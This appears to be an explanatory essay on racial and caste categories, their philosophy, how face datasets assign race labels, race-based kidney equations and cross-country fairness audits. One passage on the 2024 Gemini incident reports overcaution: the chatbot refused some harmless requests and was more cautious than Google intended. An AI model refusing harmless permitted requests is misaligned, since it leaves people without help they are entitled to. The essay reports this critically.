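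Hochman argues that neither biological nor social races exist, only racialized groups, which are groups that people mistake for biological races. He objects in part that social definitions count too many groups as races. An act of 1606 bound Scottish coalminers to their employers for life, their children generally inherited the condition, and other people held the miners in contempt. The miners would be a race under a definition by Phila Msimang, which requires stereotyping and a belief that membership is fixed and inherited. But the example does not count against Haslanger's definition, because nobody took the miners' bodies as evidence that their ancestors came from a particular region.

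The deeper disagreement is over whether a word can still refer to something real when the theory behind it is false. Haslanger thinks it often can. Hippocrates wrongly blamed cancer on an excess of black bile, but he was still talking about cancer. People once believed that monarchs got their power from God, but there are still monarchs. Kaplan, who used to think that races were socially constructed, now sides with Hochman. He says that cocktail parties exist partly because people regard them as cocktail parties, but that race is more like witchcraft, because regarding someone as a witch does not make her one.

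Hochman also argues on practical grounds that the public still hears "race" as a biological term, whatever scholars mean by it. He cites a study by Julie Shulman and Joshua Glasgow in which people who believed in races, including those who thought of them as social, were more likely to hold racist attitudes. The study was exploratory and found only a correlation, so it does not show that changing the vocabulary would make anyone less racist. Haslanger and Hochman agree that people sort one another into these groups and that the sorting does harm, so much of their dispute is about what to call the groups.

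### "This person is Black"

The theories come apart more clearly when they have to say what would make one ordinary sentence true.

| View | "This person is Black" is true if... | What M depends on besides the person |
|---|---|---|
| Root | the person meets the local rule, whatever other people believe | society and time |
| Haslanger | people in the society do (or would) see signs of African ancestry and place the person lower because of them | society and time; purpose comes in earlier, in choosing the definition |
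| Ásta | people with standing in the setting treat the person as black | the setting, the time and what those people are trying to track, which may reflect a purpose |
| Spencer | some of the person's genome comes from the African population (official US sense) | nothing, once the context has fixed the meaning |
| Hochman | never, if "Black" names a race; if it names a racialized group, when the person belongs to the group that people mistake for that race | for the racialized group, society and time |

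Except in Spencer's official sense, a label is incomplete unless it names the society, like a price with no currency. Spencer would need a DNA sample to settle whether Fernanda is black, and many Brazilians would belong to more than one of his populations. None of the five views makes her own statement decisive everywhere, but on Ásta's view it would be decisive in settings where people go by self-identification.

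### Gender as position and as identity

Leaving out self-identification is a bigger problem for theories of gender. Under Haslanger's definition, a trans woman whom everyone takes to be male is not a woman. The philosopher Katharine Jenkins avoids this by distinguishing three things that the word "gender" can refer to: a person's position in social structures, the gender other people ascribe to them, and their identity (Goldbeck 2024, *Begriffe von Geschlechtsidentität in „Ontology and Oppression"*). In effect, M becomes several functions. A trans man can have a male identity while his employer classifies him as a woman.

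Charlotte Witt, in a review of Jenkins's *Ontology and Oppression*, questions whether so many kinds of gender still form a single subject. Jenkins ties identity to the gender norms that a person experiences as applying to them, and Goldbeck argues that this excludes many trans and non-binary people, which Jenkins did not intend. Even if that account of identity fails, it is useful to distinguish what a person says about themselves from what others assume, because a record that does so can be accurate about both.

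In *Real Talk on the Metaphysics of Gender* (2018), Robin Dembroff challenges the assumption that correct classification must follow a community's working categories. Dembroff argues that if those categories are oppressive, facts about who meets them should not settle how anyone classifies people. A society's dominant categories may exclude trans men from "men" and have no place for non-binary people, but on this view that does not make it inaccurate to call a trans man a man there. One drawback is that "man" then no longer indicates how the community treats him, which matters to someone investigating discrimination. An investigator can state that separately, by writing that he is a man whose employer treats him as a woman.

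### How classifying people changes them

The philosopher Ian Hacking noticed that people, unlike rocks, react to being classified, and he called this a looping effect. Experts describe a kind of person, and schools, clinics or governments treat people according to the description. Those people come to see themselves differently and may act to fit the label or resist it. The description then no longer quite fits, so the experts revise it. Hacking's best-known example was multiple personality, where patients' behaviour and doctors' expectations changed together.

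Root describes a similar process in the history of childhood. Europeans in the sixteenth century already distinguished children from adults. Experts then grouped children aged four to twelve together to educate and protect them, and their findings shaped policies that made the distinction more important. Root thinks official races can work the same way. He argues that even if the US list of races had begun as a myth, it would have become real once it entered civil rights law, housing policy and voting rights.

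People can also change the category they are placed in. Haslanger draws on the sociologist Yen Le Espiritu, who described how immigrants from many Asian peoples, whom Americans treated as one group, developed a common Asian American identity. Kaplan thinks that movements such as black pride may even create populations with some of the qualities their members claim, though he would not call them races.

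With looping, the value of M at one time depends partly on how people applied M earlier. An old dataset may therefore mislead even if every label was correct when it was recorded. Root adds that social scientists help to conserve race whenever they sort their subjects by it, and engineers who run group fairness tests may do the same. His examples show that this can happen, but not how strong the effect is. A small effect might be worth accepting to get evidence of discrimination.

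### A local rule can be unjust

Who counts as a member of a category varies from one society to another, a claim called descriptive locality. It does not follow that outsiders may not judge the categories. That conclusion usually rests on moral relativism, the view that whether the sorting is just also varies, so that a practice is right wherever the society approves of it. A claim about membership must specify a society, but this does not show that a judgment about justice must do so too.

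If higher-caste families in a village treat Chamars as untouchable and keep them away from the well, a visitor has to report that rule to describe the village accurately. The visitor can also call the rule unjust without contradicting the report. But it would be wrong to write that Chamars are unclean, because that states the belief behind the rule as a fact about the people.

Sometimes the injustice lies in the category itself. Jenkins (2020), in *Ontic Injustice*, argues that belonging to a social category partly consists in living under certain constraints, and that these constraints can themselves wrong a person. In *Gender and Ontic Injustice*, Jenkins gives "slave" as a clear example. Even a slave with a mild owner is another person's property. "Untouchable" looks like another case. "Scheduled Caste" does not, even though it covers many of the same communities, because the legal status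 brings protections. A description that treats the two terms as synonyms is therefore mistaken about both the facts and the morality.

Colonial governments often cited the customs of the people they ruled as a reason for ruling them, which gives relativists good reason to distrust confident outsiders. But this history does not make every outside judgment false, and anyone who condemns colonial rule in general is already judging across societies. It is also unclear whose approval counts when members of a society disagree. B. R. Ambedkar, who came from a caste that others treated as untouchable, called for the end of caste in *Annihilation of Caste* (1936), and India's 1950 constitution abolished untouchability. Deferring to "what Indian society thinks" would have meant choosing between him and his opponents.

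A person can think the right policy differs between countries without being a relativist. Someone who believes that no government should put minorities in danger might oppose an ethnic register where officials could use it for arrests, but support a census question about ethnicity where it would expose discrimination.

### What an outsider can correct

Suppose an American tells Fernanda's neighbours that they are wrong to see her as white. If he means only that Americans would classify her differently, he is right, but the neighbours never denied that. He is like a visitor to London who insists that the first floor is really the second. Spencer's genetic evidence would not support him, because Spencer's argument is about what Americans mean by "race".

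An outsider can criticize a definition with more confidence when it depends on a factual belief. Root points out that the American rule of assigning race by biological parents makes sense only to people who believe in race genes, and there are none. The caste belief that sharing a well can make someone impure is also false. Haslanger and Hochman disagree about whether refuting such a belief also shows that the category isn't real, but the belief is false on either view. Outsiders can also notice when officials misapply their own rule, or when a rule does not serve its stated purpose. For example, if Brazil means its quotas to compensate for discrimination by appearance, a commission that judged applicants by their grandparents would be using the wrong test.

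All of this requires knowing the local rule, and outsiders often do not. A critic who has read about the four varnas but never heard of jatis may condemn a system the village does not use and miss the one that determines who can marry whom.

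## Where do dataset labels come from, and do datasets agree?

A developer who downloads a set of labeled faces usually has only the labels and any notes that came with them. To find out what "White" means in that dataset, the developer has to reconstruct the choices that led to a face getting that label.

Researchers usually take race categories from a census, a law or an earlier dataset. They gather photographs, often by searching the web for keywords, and then annotators or models pick a category for each face. Other researchers reuse the labeled faces, sometimes to build a new dataset with a new name.

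### Choosing the list

*How We've Taught Algorithms to See Identity* (Scheuerman, Wade and colleagues, 2020) examined 92 image databases that face researchers had used and found no standard list of races. PubFig, a collection of photographs of public figures, used the labels White, Asian, Black and Indian. MS-Celeb-1M, a Microsoft collection of celebrity photographs that is no longer available, used "Caucasian", "Mongoloid" and "Negroid", which its creators described as all the major races in the world. The Radboud Faces Database used only "Caucasian" and "Moroccan". Those two labels make sense for a Dutch university that photographed local people, some of them Dutch Moroccans, but they wouldn't work for the world's population.

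The 10K US Adult Faces database took its seven race categories, which included Hispanic, Middle Eastern and "other", from the background questions that online workers commonly answer in surveys. It compared its figures with the 1990 US census, although the census used different categories.

Sometimes the law sets the categories. New York City's Local Law 144 forbids employers to use software that scores or screens job applicants unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. When the city began enforcing the law in July 2023, its rules used the racial and ethnic categories from the form on which large US employers report their workforce to the federal government: Hispanic or Latino, White, Black or African American, Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander, Asian, Native American or Alaska Native, and two or more races. The auditor calculates an "impact ratio" for each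 category by dividing its selection rate by the highest rate of any category. If the software selects 40% of white applicants, the highest rate, and 30% of Asian applicants, the impact ratio for Asian applicants is 0.75.

A fixed list makes audits comparable, and it stops an employer from choosing categories that hide a gap. But the federal form, like the 1997 standard, counted Iranians as white, so an audit could not show how the software treated them. The form would also count both a Brahmin and a Chamar as Asian. The city told auditors not to guess an applicant's race when it was missing, so they had only what applicants chose to report.

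### Putting a label on a face

Most face datasets rely on ascription, and few come with a description of how hard cases were settled. MORPH, a database of photographs from public records, is an exception. The records gave conflicting races for 33 people. For some of them, MORPH's creators kept the race that appeared at least half the time. For others, they looked at the photographs and chose a race if they widely agreed on one. They put people whose race they found difficult to guess, including some of mixed descent, in "Other". A researcher who later compares error rates for "Other" and "White" may therefore be comparing white people with people whose race was hard to guess from a photograph.

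Annotators also differ in how they classify people. Khan and Fu cite research in which people's own racial identity affected how they classified others, and in which observers agreed less about faces that were neither white nor black. The sociologist Edward Telles found that observers in Brazil classified lighter-skinned people more consistently than darker-skinned people. A different group of annotators could therefore produce different labels, even with the same list and photographs.

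These choices are harder to trace when a dataset reuses photographs from older collections, as three of the four datasets that Khan and Fu tested did. One of them, Racial Faces in the Wild (RFW), took its photographs from MS-Celeb-1M, so it could include only people whom Microsoft's researchers had already counted as celebrities.

ImageNet, a large image collection first released in 2009, is a well-known case of labels that spread before anyone had properly checked them. Its creators took their categories from WordNet, a database of English words, searched the web for pictures of each noun, and paid online workers to confirm that the pictures matched. This worked well for nouns like "dog" and "teapot", but WordNet's branch for "person" also contained racial slurs, insults and judgements of character, and the workers matched photographs of real people to many of them.

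In 2019 an online art project let people upload a photograph of themselves and see which of these labels a classifier trained on ImageNet would give them. Some of the results were racist. ImageNet's creators, who had been reviewing the branch, reported that 1,593 of its 2,832 categories were potentially offensive and began removing them, along with about 600,000 images. They also asked people how easily they could picture the other 1,239 categories, and only 158 were rated easy to picture. For example, a photograph seldom shows whether someone is a philanthropist. The removal did not affect copies that other researchers had already downloaded.

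### What the documentation leaves out

ImageNet's categories had a source that anyone could look up, but many image databases don't explain where their race and gender categories came from. Scheuerman and colleagues examined 92 databases, 15 of which had a race label on each image. Nine of the 15 explained neither the source of the categories nor how the labels were assigned. Three explained only how the labels were assigned, and three explained both. Gender labels were explained even less often. Of the 33 databases that had them, 29 explained neither, perhaps because their creators thought "male" and "female" needed no explanation.

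Fairness research does not use a consistent set of racial categories. Abdu, Pasquetto and Jacobs (2023), in *An Empirical Analysis of Racial Categories in the Algorithmic Fairness Literature*, read 60 papers that mentioned race from the first three years of FAccT, a leading fairness conference. Only 24 named specific racial categories, and those 24 used 14 different schemes. The most common scheme, used in 11 papers, had two categories, black and white or close equivalents. Although many papers borrowed the language of US discrimination law, none used the exact list from the US census.

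Another 12 papers used race as an abstract variable in their mathematics without specifying the categories. *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (2019) had already criticized this practice for treating groups as interchangeable and obscuring the particular discrimination each faces.

A study of policing in Chicago and a study of skin cancer software may well need different categories, as Abdu and colleagues accept. But only 9 of the 24 papers gave any reason for their choice of categories, and some of the reasons were about convenience. One team kept the categories that the Los Angeles City Attorney's Office used in its files. Another needed two groups because some of the algorithms it was comparing could not handle more. A third had no data on race or any similar attribute, so it used the first yes-or-no variable in the dataset as a substitute.

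Only three of the 24 papers said how they handled people of more than one race. One put them in a "mixed" category, one counted them as "other" and one left them out. Abdu and colleagues warn that someone free to choose a classification scheme could pick one that makes a system appear fair. They did not find anyone doing this, but readers could not have detected it in the 15 papers that gave no reason for their choice of scheme. The sample covers only one conference up to 2020, and a single researcher coded the papers.

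Mickel (2024), in *Racial/Ethnic Categories in AI and Algorithmic Fairness*, tested how much it matters which people a vague label such as "non-white" covers. The data came from Broward County, Florida, where courts used COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Mickel trained a simple model several times to make the same prediction, without using race as an input, and changed whose records it learned from. In one version all the non-white people were black, and in another they were all Hispanic. A researcher could have described either version as "white and non-white".

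Overall accuracy stayed close to 68%. But among black defendants who did not reoffend, the model trained on white and black people wrongly predicted that 41.0% would, compared with 34.8% for the model trained on white and Hispanic people. The results for smaller groups are less informative. Accuracy for people labeled "Other" ranged from 62.3% to 65.2% across all the versions, but the percentages imply that the test included only about 69 such people, so the highest and lowest figures differ by two correct predictions.

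Mickel proposes CIRCSheets, a questionnaire for people who create datasets or models. It asks who decided each person's category, what happened to people who chose more than one, and which country the categories were meant for. When Mickel filled it in for the COMPAS data, he answered "unclear" to many of the questions, including whether defendants or officials had chosen the recorded race. Dataset creators need to answer these questions, because later users often can't.

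### Four datasets with the same labels

Datasets that share a list of categories may still disagree about who belongs in each one. To measure this, Khan and Fu trained four classifiers, each on a different dataset with the standard four labels. One dataset, FairFace, listed Southeast Asians separately, so Khan and Fu used a small crosswalk to merge them with East Asians.

Khan and Fu trained each of four classifiers on 80% of the faces in its own dataset, then gave all four the same faces. If "White" meant the same thing in every dataset, a classifier should do about as well on the other datasets as on the faces held back from its own.

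| Dataset | Photographs | People | Accuracy on its own faces | Average accuracy on the other three | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced Faces in the Wild (BFW) | 20,000 | 800 | 90.3% | 72.2% | 20.0% |
| RFW | 40,573 | 11,400 | 93.0% | 80.8% | 13.1% |
| FairFace | 71,781 | 71,781 | 85.7% | 81.0% | 5.5% |
| LAOFIW | 9,906 | 9,906 | 80.9% | 76.5% | 5.4% |

All four classifiers did worse on average on the other datasets, but they still matched those datasets' labels far more often than chance, so the datasets have a good deal in common. The two largest losses probably overstate how much the datasets disagree. BFW and RFW have several photographs of each person, so their classifiers may have been tested partly on new pictures of people who were also in the training data, which would raise the scores in the fourth column. Some datasets are also easier to classify. The classifier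 trained on LAOFIW, a collection of faces labeled by ancestral origin, did better on BFW and RFW than on LAOFIW itself.

Accuracy treats one dataset's labels as correct. To measure agreement without doing that, Khan and Fu used Fleiss's kappa, a standard score for how often several raters give the same answer. Suppose that three of the four classifiers call a face White and one calls it South Asian. Four classifiers make six pairs, and three of those pairs agree, so agreement on that face is 0.5. Averaging over all the faces gives the observed agreement, P. Some of it would occur even if the classifiers picked labels at random, so kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance, C, and rescales the result:

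κ = (P − C) / (1 − C)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If all four labels were equally common, C would be 0.25, and an observed agreement of 0.85 would give a kappa of 0.8. Khan and Fu mostly compare kappa scores with one another, because it is hard to say what score is high enough.

### Did the rules conflict, or did the classifiers need more faces?

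The classifiers might have disagreed because annotators of one dataset labeled a certain kind of face White while annotators of another labeled it South Asian. Or one classifier's training data might have included no similar faces, so its label was a guess. The second explanation is plausible because each dataset uses thousands of faces to represent billions of people.

To tell these apart, Khan and Fu split each dataset into three parts and trained a new classifier on each part. Each new classifier had a third as much data as the original, but the three from each dataset learned from labels made under the same rules. Those three should have agreed with one another less than the four original classifiers did if the main problem was too little data, and more if the datasets' rules conflicted.

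On average, classifiers trained on parts of the same dataset agreed with one another more than the original four did. On FairFace's photographs, for example, mean kappa was 0.549 for the original four and 0.596 for the classifiers trained on parts of the other datasets. The gains on the other three sets of photographs ranged from 0.019 to 0.067. Classifiers trained on thirds of LAOFIW were the exception, agreeing with one another less than the original four did. LAOFIW was also the smallest dataset, with about 3,300 faces in each third, so lack of data may explain this.

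Khan and Fu conclude that the datasets' labeling rules conflict. The test is good evidence that the number of faces does not explain most of the disagreement. It is weaker evidence that the rules conflict, because the three parts of a dataset share a pool of photographs as well as labeling rules. If a dataset has almost no Ethiopians, all three of its classifiers may make the same mistake about them, which would look like a shared labeling rule.

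Khan and Fu also found that the disagreement was systematic. They used BFW and RFW, which have many pictures of the same person, to count how often the classifiers gave that person the same label. For example, someone with 25 photographs receives 100 predictions from four classifiers, and if 90 of them are "White", the person scores 0.9. If errors were random, most people would have a few odd results, but the classifiers were nearly unanimous about some people and kept disagreeing about others. Whether a particular person counted as White could therefore depend on which dataset a developer used.

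### Agreement on a stereotype

The classifiers agreed most about faces labeled Black, with an average kappa of 0.78, followed by Asian (0.73), South Asian (0.645) and White (0.615). Khan and Fu suspected that agreement was highest for Black faces because the datasets define the category too narrowly, including only people who fit a common image of a Black person.

To check, they collected photographs of people from eight ethnic groups, two for each racial category, and chose groups that live far apart. They gathered the pictures by hand from lists of politicians and athletes, festivals of particular ethnic groups, and the work of travel photographers who had noted their subjects' ethnicity.

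| Ethnic group | Region | Faces | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | East Asia | 34 | 0.96 |
| Filipino | Southeast Asia | 32 | 0.47 |
| Icelandic | Northern Europe | 27 | 0.94 |
| Sardinian | Southern Europe | 36 | 0.49 |
| Gambian | West Africa | 46 | 0.89 |
| Ethiopian | East Africa | 49 | 0.58 |
| Bengali | Eastern South Asia | 47 | 0.70 |
| Balochi | Western South Asia | 27 | 0.35 |

In each pair, the classifiers agreed much more about one group than the other. Khan and Fu suggest that the gap between Gambians and Ethiopians results from the use of American photographs, since most African Americans have ancestors from West or Central Africa.

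These samples are very small, with 298 faces in all. Athletes and festival-goers may not be representative of their group, and photographs from one festival may have similar lighting and clothes. The exact scores are imprecise, and another 27 Balochi faces might give a noticeably different figure. But the gap between 0.96 and 0.35 is large, and the same pattern appears in all four pairs. Developers therefore have good reason to check which ethnic groups a dataset contains before treating high agreement as a sign of quality.

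This is also why adding more faces to each racial category may not make a dataset more diverse. A developer could double the number of faces labeled Black and still have almost no East Africans. Some researchers have proposed labeling skin tone or other visible features instead of race.

### Labels made by models

Since Khan and Fu's study, models have taken over some of the labeling. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used models to label LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned web images that developers have used to train image models. Software drew a box around each person in the images. After discarding tiny boxes, the researchers had 199,931,986 left, and they labeled each for perceived gender and for perceived race or ethnicity. Many people appear more than once, so the number of individuals is smaller.

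The researchers combined the categories of three earlier datasets into a list of seven: Black, East Asian, Latino or Hispanic, Middle Eastern or North African, South Asian, Southeast Asian, and White. They write that no list could be objectively valid, and that this one mixes skin colour, geography and ethnicity. They kept it so that other researchers could compare results.

To find examples for training a classifier, the researchers first matched each category to a set of keywords, including country names grouped mainly by United Nations region, and collected pictures whose captions contained them. "Kenya" was a keyword for Black and "Brazil" for Latino. They made some changes to the UN's grouping that they call subjective, such as moving Iran from South Asian to Middle Eastern. They also say they moved Sudan to Black, but their published keyword list still has it under Middle Eastern. It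 is therefore hard to be sure which rule they applied, even though the dataset is unusually well documented.

They then took a million boxes for each category and asked three vision-language models, which answer questions about images, to choose the person's race from a list or answer that it was unclear. The researchers kept a box only if all three answers matched the keyword. They took 25,000 of the remaining boxes for each category, added a set that all three models had called unclear, and trained a classifier, which labeled the rest of LAION-400M.

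This filter makes the labels more consistent by removing people who don't fit. Suppose a caption said Fernanda was from Brazil. If all three models called her Black, which is her own answer, the researchers would have discarded the picture because the keyword pointed to Latino. They would also have discarded it if the models had disagreed. They would even have discarded a picture of a Jamaican whom all three models called Black, because the keyword list puts Jamaica under Latino.

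The three models' labels all matched the keyword for 33.5% of the pictures collected for Black, but only 2.7% of those collected for Latino. That left 26,809 Latino pictures, and the researchers used nearly all of them. The classifier therefore learned the category "Latino" from the small fraction of pictures that all three models had labeled Latino.

The classifier labeled about 87% of held-out pictures correctly, and it did better on Latino faces than on East Asian or Southeast Asian ones. But those pictures had passed through the same filter, so the test mainly shows that the classifier had learned what the models' labels for each group had in common. It provides little evidence about the Latin Americans whose pictures the filter had removed.

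To compare the classifier with human judgement, the researchers had two people label 648 images. The two labellers' agreement with each other was only 0.654 on Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between two raters. The classifier's average agreement with them was almost as high, at 0.638, which is a good result if the aim is to imitate human observers. But there was no settled human answer to imitate, because the labellers often disagreed about who was White, Latino or Middle Eastern, and about who was East Asian or Southeast Asian.

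The final file has a single label for each box, so later users can't see this disagreement. More than half of the boxes are labeled "unclear", but a person whom one observer would call White and another Latino can still appear only as "White". A new model trained and graded on these labels will score well by reproducing how the first models labeled people. Girrbach and colleagues warn that automatic labeling risks turning passing human biases into "a seemingly objective ground truth". They chose three models with different training data to reduce the influence of any one model's quirks. This helps with errors that the models make independently, but not with a stereotype they all learned from the web.

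They went ahead because people could not label 200 million boxes by hand, and without labels nobody could measure how the collection as a whole portrays different groups. They found that people labeled Middle Eastern appeared with crime-related words in captions about three times as often as their share of the dataset would predict, and people labeled Black about one and a half times as often. They also argue that models already associate appearance with race, so researchers need to know where those associations come from. They release the race and gender labels only on request, for research on bias, and rule out uses such as surveillance and commercial profiling.

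For that purpose, labeling people by how they look to others makes sense, because a model that learns from captioned pictures can only use their appearance. However, the keywords for Middle Eastern included countries such as Iraq and Syria, and many pictures of these countries probably come from war reporting. If the classifier learned to treat signs of conflict as signs of ethnicity, the link with crime words would look stronger than it is. The labels are much less suitable for counting Latin Americans in LAION-400M, since the researchers' filter rejected 97% of the pictures they had collected for that category.

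## What goes wrong when one country's categories are used in another?

Even a carefully recorded category can cause errors abroad, because people base other things on it, such as medical corrections or fairness tests. The best-measured example is in medicine. For about twenty years, American laboratories reported higher kidney function for black patients than for other patients of the same age and sex with the same blood test result. Researchers elsewhere often copied this correction. *Measurement of kidney function in Malawi, South Africa, and Uganda* (Fabian, Kalyesubula and colleagues, 2022) reviewed research from African countries published between 2008 and 2018. Of the studies that used the older US equation, 31% applied the correction, as did 42% of those that used the newer one.

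### A correction that fitted one population

Doctors assess kidney function by the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), roughly how much blood plasma the kidneys filter each minute, scaled to a standard body size. Measuring it directly requires injecting a tracer and taking samples over several hours, so laboratories usually estimate it from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that builds up in the blood when the kidneys filter poorly. Muscular people also produce more creatinine, so an equation for estimating GFR has to include some guess at how much is normal for each patient.

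Mohottige, Olabisi and Boulware (2023), in *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation*, describe how race became part of that guess. In 1999 US researchers fitted an equation to 1,070 kidney patients whose GFR they had measured, and tested it on another 558. Black patients, about 12% of the total, had a higher GFR on average than white patients with the same creatinine, age and sex, so the equation multiplied their estimates by 1.180. A shorter version, recalibrated in 2006 for standardised creatinine tests, used 1.212:

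GFR = 175 × creatinine^(−1.154) × age^(−0.203) × 0.742 (if female) × 1.212 (if black)

For a 50-year-old man with 1.4 milligrams of creatinine per decilitre of blood, the equation gives an estimated glomerular filtration rate (GFR) of 54 without the race multiplier and 65 with it. A GFR below 60 for more than three months counts as chronic kidney disease, so the man's recorded race could decide whether he was diagnosed. A new equation in 2009, based on a larger pool of studies, reduced the multiplier to 1.159.

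Study staff assigned the race labels behind the 1999 equation without explicit criteria, probably by skin colour, and the analysis counted 87 Hispanic, 17 Asian and 23 "other" patients as white. To explain the multiplier, the researchers suggested that black people have more muscle on average, but Mohottige and colleagues argue that the studies behind this claim were badly flawed and that diet, among other things, may have played a part. The multiplier therefore described a difference between two groups of patients without establishing its cause, so nobody could tell from the US data whether the same cause operated in Kinshasa.

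Researchers in other countries checked the equations by measuring people's GFR with a tracer and comparing it with the estimates. *Performance of creatinine- or cystatin C-based equations to estimate glomerular filtration rate* (Bukabau, Yayo and colleagues, 2019) tested 210 adults in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and 284 in Ivory Coast. *No Race-Ethnicity Adjustment in CKD-EPI Equations Is Required* (Rocha, Garcia and colleagues, 2020) tested 100 kidney patients in Brazil, 61 of them black or mixed-race. *Systematic review of international studies evaluating MDRD and CKD-EPI* (Umeukeje, Koonce and colleagues, 2022) compared 12 such studies, including several from South Africa. In the table, a positive error means the equation made people's kidneys look healthier than they were.

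| People tested | Equation | Error with multiplier | Error without it | Estimates within 30% of measured GFR (with / without) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 494 adults, Congo and Ivory Coast (Bukabau and colleagues) | 2009 | +13.3 | 0.0 | 64.6% / 77.7% |
| 61 black or mixed-race kidney patients, Brazil (Rocha and colleagues) | 2009 | +8.6 | +0.6 | 67.2% / 75.4% |
| 100 black patients with or at risk of kidney disease, South Africa (Umeukeje and colleagues) | 2006 | +13.1 | +1.9 | 52% / 74% |
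| 80 adults of mixed ancestry, South Africa (Umeukeje and colleagues) | 2009 | +20.3 | +7.9 | 47.5% / 72.5% |

(The South African errors are medians and the others are means.)

The multiplier made the estimates worse in every row, though some of the evidence is thin. In Brazil, the difference in the last column is due to five patients. The US equation also had only two categories, black and non-black, so the Brazilian researchers had to decide how to classify *pardo* patients. They judged each patient's colour by eye and grouped *pretos* and *pardos* together. In an earlier survey by the same group, the 1,303 participants classified themselves instead. That survey found no difference in creatinine between white, brown and black residents of Niterói, a city near Rio de Janeiro, but it did not measure their GFR.

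The Congolese and Ivorian results are more mixed than they appear in the table. The older equation's estimates were 8.2 too high with the multiplier and 7.8 too low without it. Among the 80 people whose measured GFR was below 60, the 2009 equation had no significant bias with the multiplier but was 7.7 too low without it. These patients' treatment depends most on the estimate, but neither version was accurate for them. Without the multiplier, fewer than a third of their estimates came within 30% of the measured value, and adding it did not significantly change that share.

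The multiplier did not work consistently even within the United States. Eleven of the 12 studies in the review tested the 2009 equation, and Umeukeje and colleagues report that dropping the multiplier reduced bias in ten of them. The exception used the pooled US data used to develop the equation. Two of the ten were also American, but one had mixed results. Its estimates for participants without HIV were 5.1 too high with the multiplier and 8.2 too low without it.

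### Taking race out of the equation

The American campaign against the multiplier was mainly about American patients. Black Americans develop kidney failure at two to four times the rate of white Americans, and a higher estimate of kidney function can delay their treatment. In one study that Mohottige and colleagues cite, black patients would have reached the threshold for the transplant waiting list 1.9 years sooner without the multiplier. The multiplier's defenders worried that lower estimates would lead doctors to give black patients too little chemotherapy or deny them metformin, a diabetes drug. In 2021, after considering 26 approaches, a task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended a new equation that leaves race out.

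The new equation is also inaccurate in US data, where its estimates are somewhat too low for black adults and too high for everyone else. Williams (2023), in *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment*, objects that it is projected to remove the diagnosis from 5.51 million non-black adults. He also points out that the old equations were meant to lead to the same treatment recommendations for black and non-black patients with the same measured GFR. That is a reasonable defence of using the multiplier where it fits, but not a reason for a hospital in Abidjan to use it.

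The federation of European laboratories still supports the 2009 equation, but without its multiplier for black patients, according to *CYSTATIN C*, a review of kidney testing in people with diabetes. *Test accuracy of glomerular filtration rate estimation with creatinine and cystatin C*, a study of adults in England with moderate kidney disease, offers some support for this position. Dropping the multiplier did not significantly reduce accuracy for black participants, while the 2021 creatinine equation was less accurate for them than for white participants.

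Removing race did not make the American equation suitable for Africa either. Fabian and colleagues measured GFR in 2,578 adults in Malawi, South Africa and Uganda. The 2021 equation overestimated it by a median of 15 points, and the 2009 equation without its race multiplier by 12. About 19% of participants had a measured GFR below 60, but only 5% had an estimate that low with the 2021 equation. The researchers suspect that lower muscle mass is part of the reason. They could not fit a better creatinine equation to their own data. An equation based on cystatin C, a blood protein that depends less on muscle, underestimated GFR by a median of only 2 points.

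The race multiplier was therefore only the most visible local assumption in the equation. The numbers applied to creatinine and age also came from particular patients. A developer who deletes the race field from a model has the same problem, because the rest of the model still reflects the people in its training data.

### A passing average

A broad category can also hide a failure completely. Suppose a company tests a system on 1,000 people labeled Asian. The system makes errors for 2% of the 900 people who belong to some groups and for 20% of the 100 people who belong to another. The smaller group makes up a tenth of the people tested but has 20 of the 38 errors. If the error rate for white people is 4%, the system still passes a fairness test that compares the two categories, because the overall rate for people labeled Asian is 3.8%.

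The pass is even less informative abroad. If the small group made up 600 of every 1,000 people labeled Asian in another country, the same system would make 128 errors, a rate of 12.8%, solely because the mix of people under the label is different. Such differences between countries are common. In England and Wales, for example, most people in the census's Asian category have roots in India, Pakistan or Bangladesh, which is not true of Asian Americans.

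Researchers tried to make the 2009 kidney equation work worldwide by replacing its two racial categories with four, including a separate one for Asian patients. Mohottige and colleagues report that both versions still had errors of nearly 30 to 35 points in Japanese and South African patients. Adding an "Asian" category did not help much when the number assigned to it did not fit patients in Japan.

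One remedy is to test smaller groups, but this makes each result less certain. If the company had tested only 20 people from the badly served group and found four errors, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 42%. *Identities are not Interchangeable* (Wang, 2025) points out that New York City's rules for hiring software let auditors leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. That avoids publishing unreliable figures, but the people left out may be the ones the software treats worst. A cutoff also has different effects in different places. American Indians and Alaska Natives, for example, are about 3% of the US population but about 22% of Alaska's. Where numbers are too small for statistics, Wang suggests interviews, which can also show which groups to separate in the next test.

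### When the remedy misfires

A developer's attempt to correct a bias sometimes causes the error. In February 2024, some of the pictures that Google's chatbot Gemini produced when asked for German soldiers from 1943 showed black and Asian people in uniform. Google suspended Gemini's ability to generate images of people, and Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president, explained the failure in a company blog post on 23 February.

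Raghavan wrote that Google had tuned Gemini's image generator to show a range of people because its users live all over the world. Someone who asks for football players, for instance, probably does not want to see only one ethnicity. But the tuning did not account for requests where a range was clearly wrong, including those about particular historical settings. Gemini had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

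In his account, he did not blame American racial categories or say which categories the tuning used. The incident is therefore weak evidence that Google exported an American list. It is better evidence of a more general mistake, applying a remedy without checking the assumption behind it. A mixed group is plausible for "football players in London" but absurd for "German soldiers in 1943". A request for a picture of a present-day village council in rural Japan could fail in the same way.

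A remedy can also produce the wrong kind of variety. An image generator could vary skin colour in its pictures of Indian weddings and still show only upper-caste Hindu ceremonies. A reviewer who checked only for a range of skin tones would approve the pictures.

Google began letting Gemini generate images of people again in August 2024, using a newer model, Imagen 3, and starting with paying subscribers who used Gemini in English. Google still barred photorealistic pictures of identifiable people and all pictures of children. In 2025 it gave free users tools to create and edit pictures of people. The suspension is over, but its lesson about untested assumptions still applies to any model that adjusts its pictures for diversity.

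### Why a finding about one group may not hold for another

A method designed for one group can fail in the same way when it is applied to another group in the same country. Wang argues that fairness researchers too often treat race, gender, age and disability as interchangeable.

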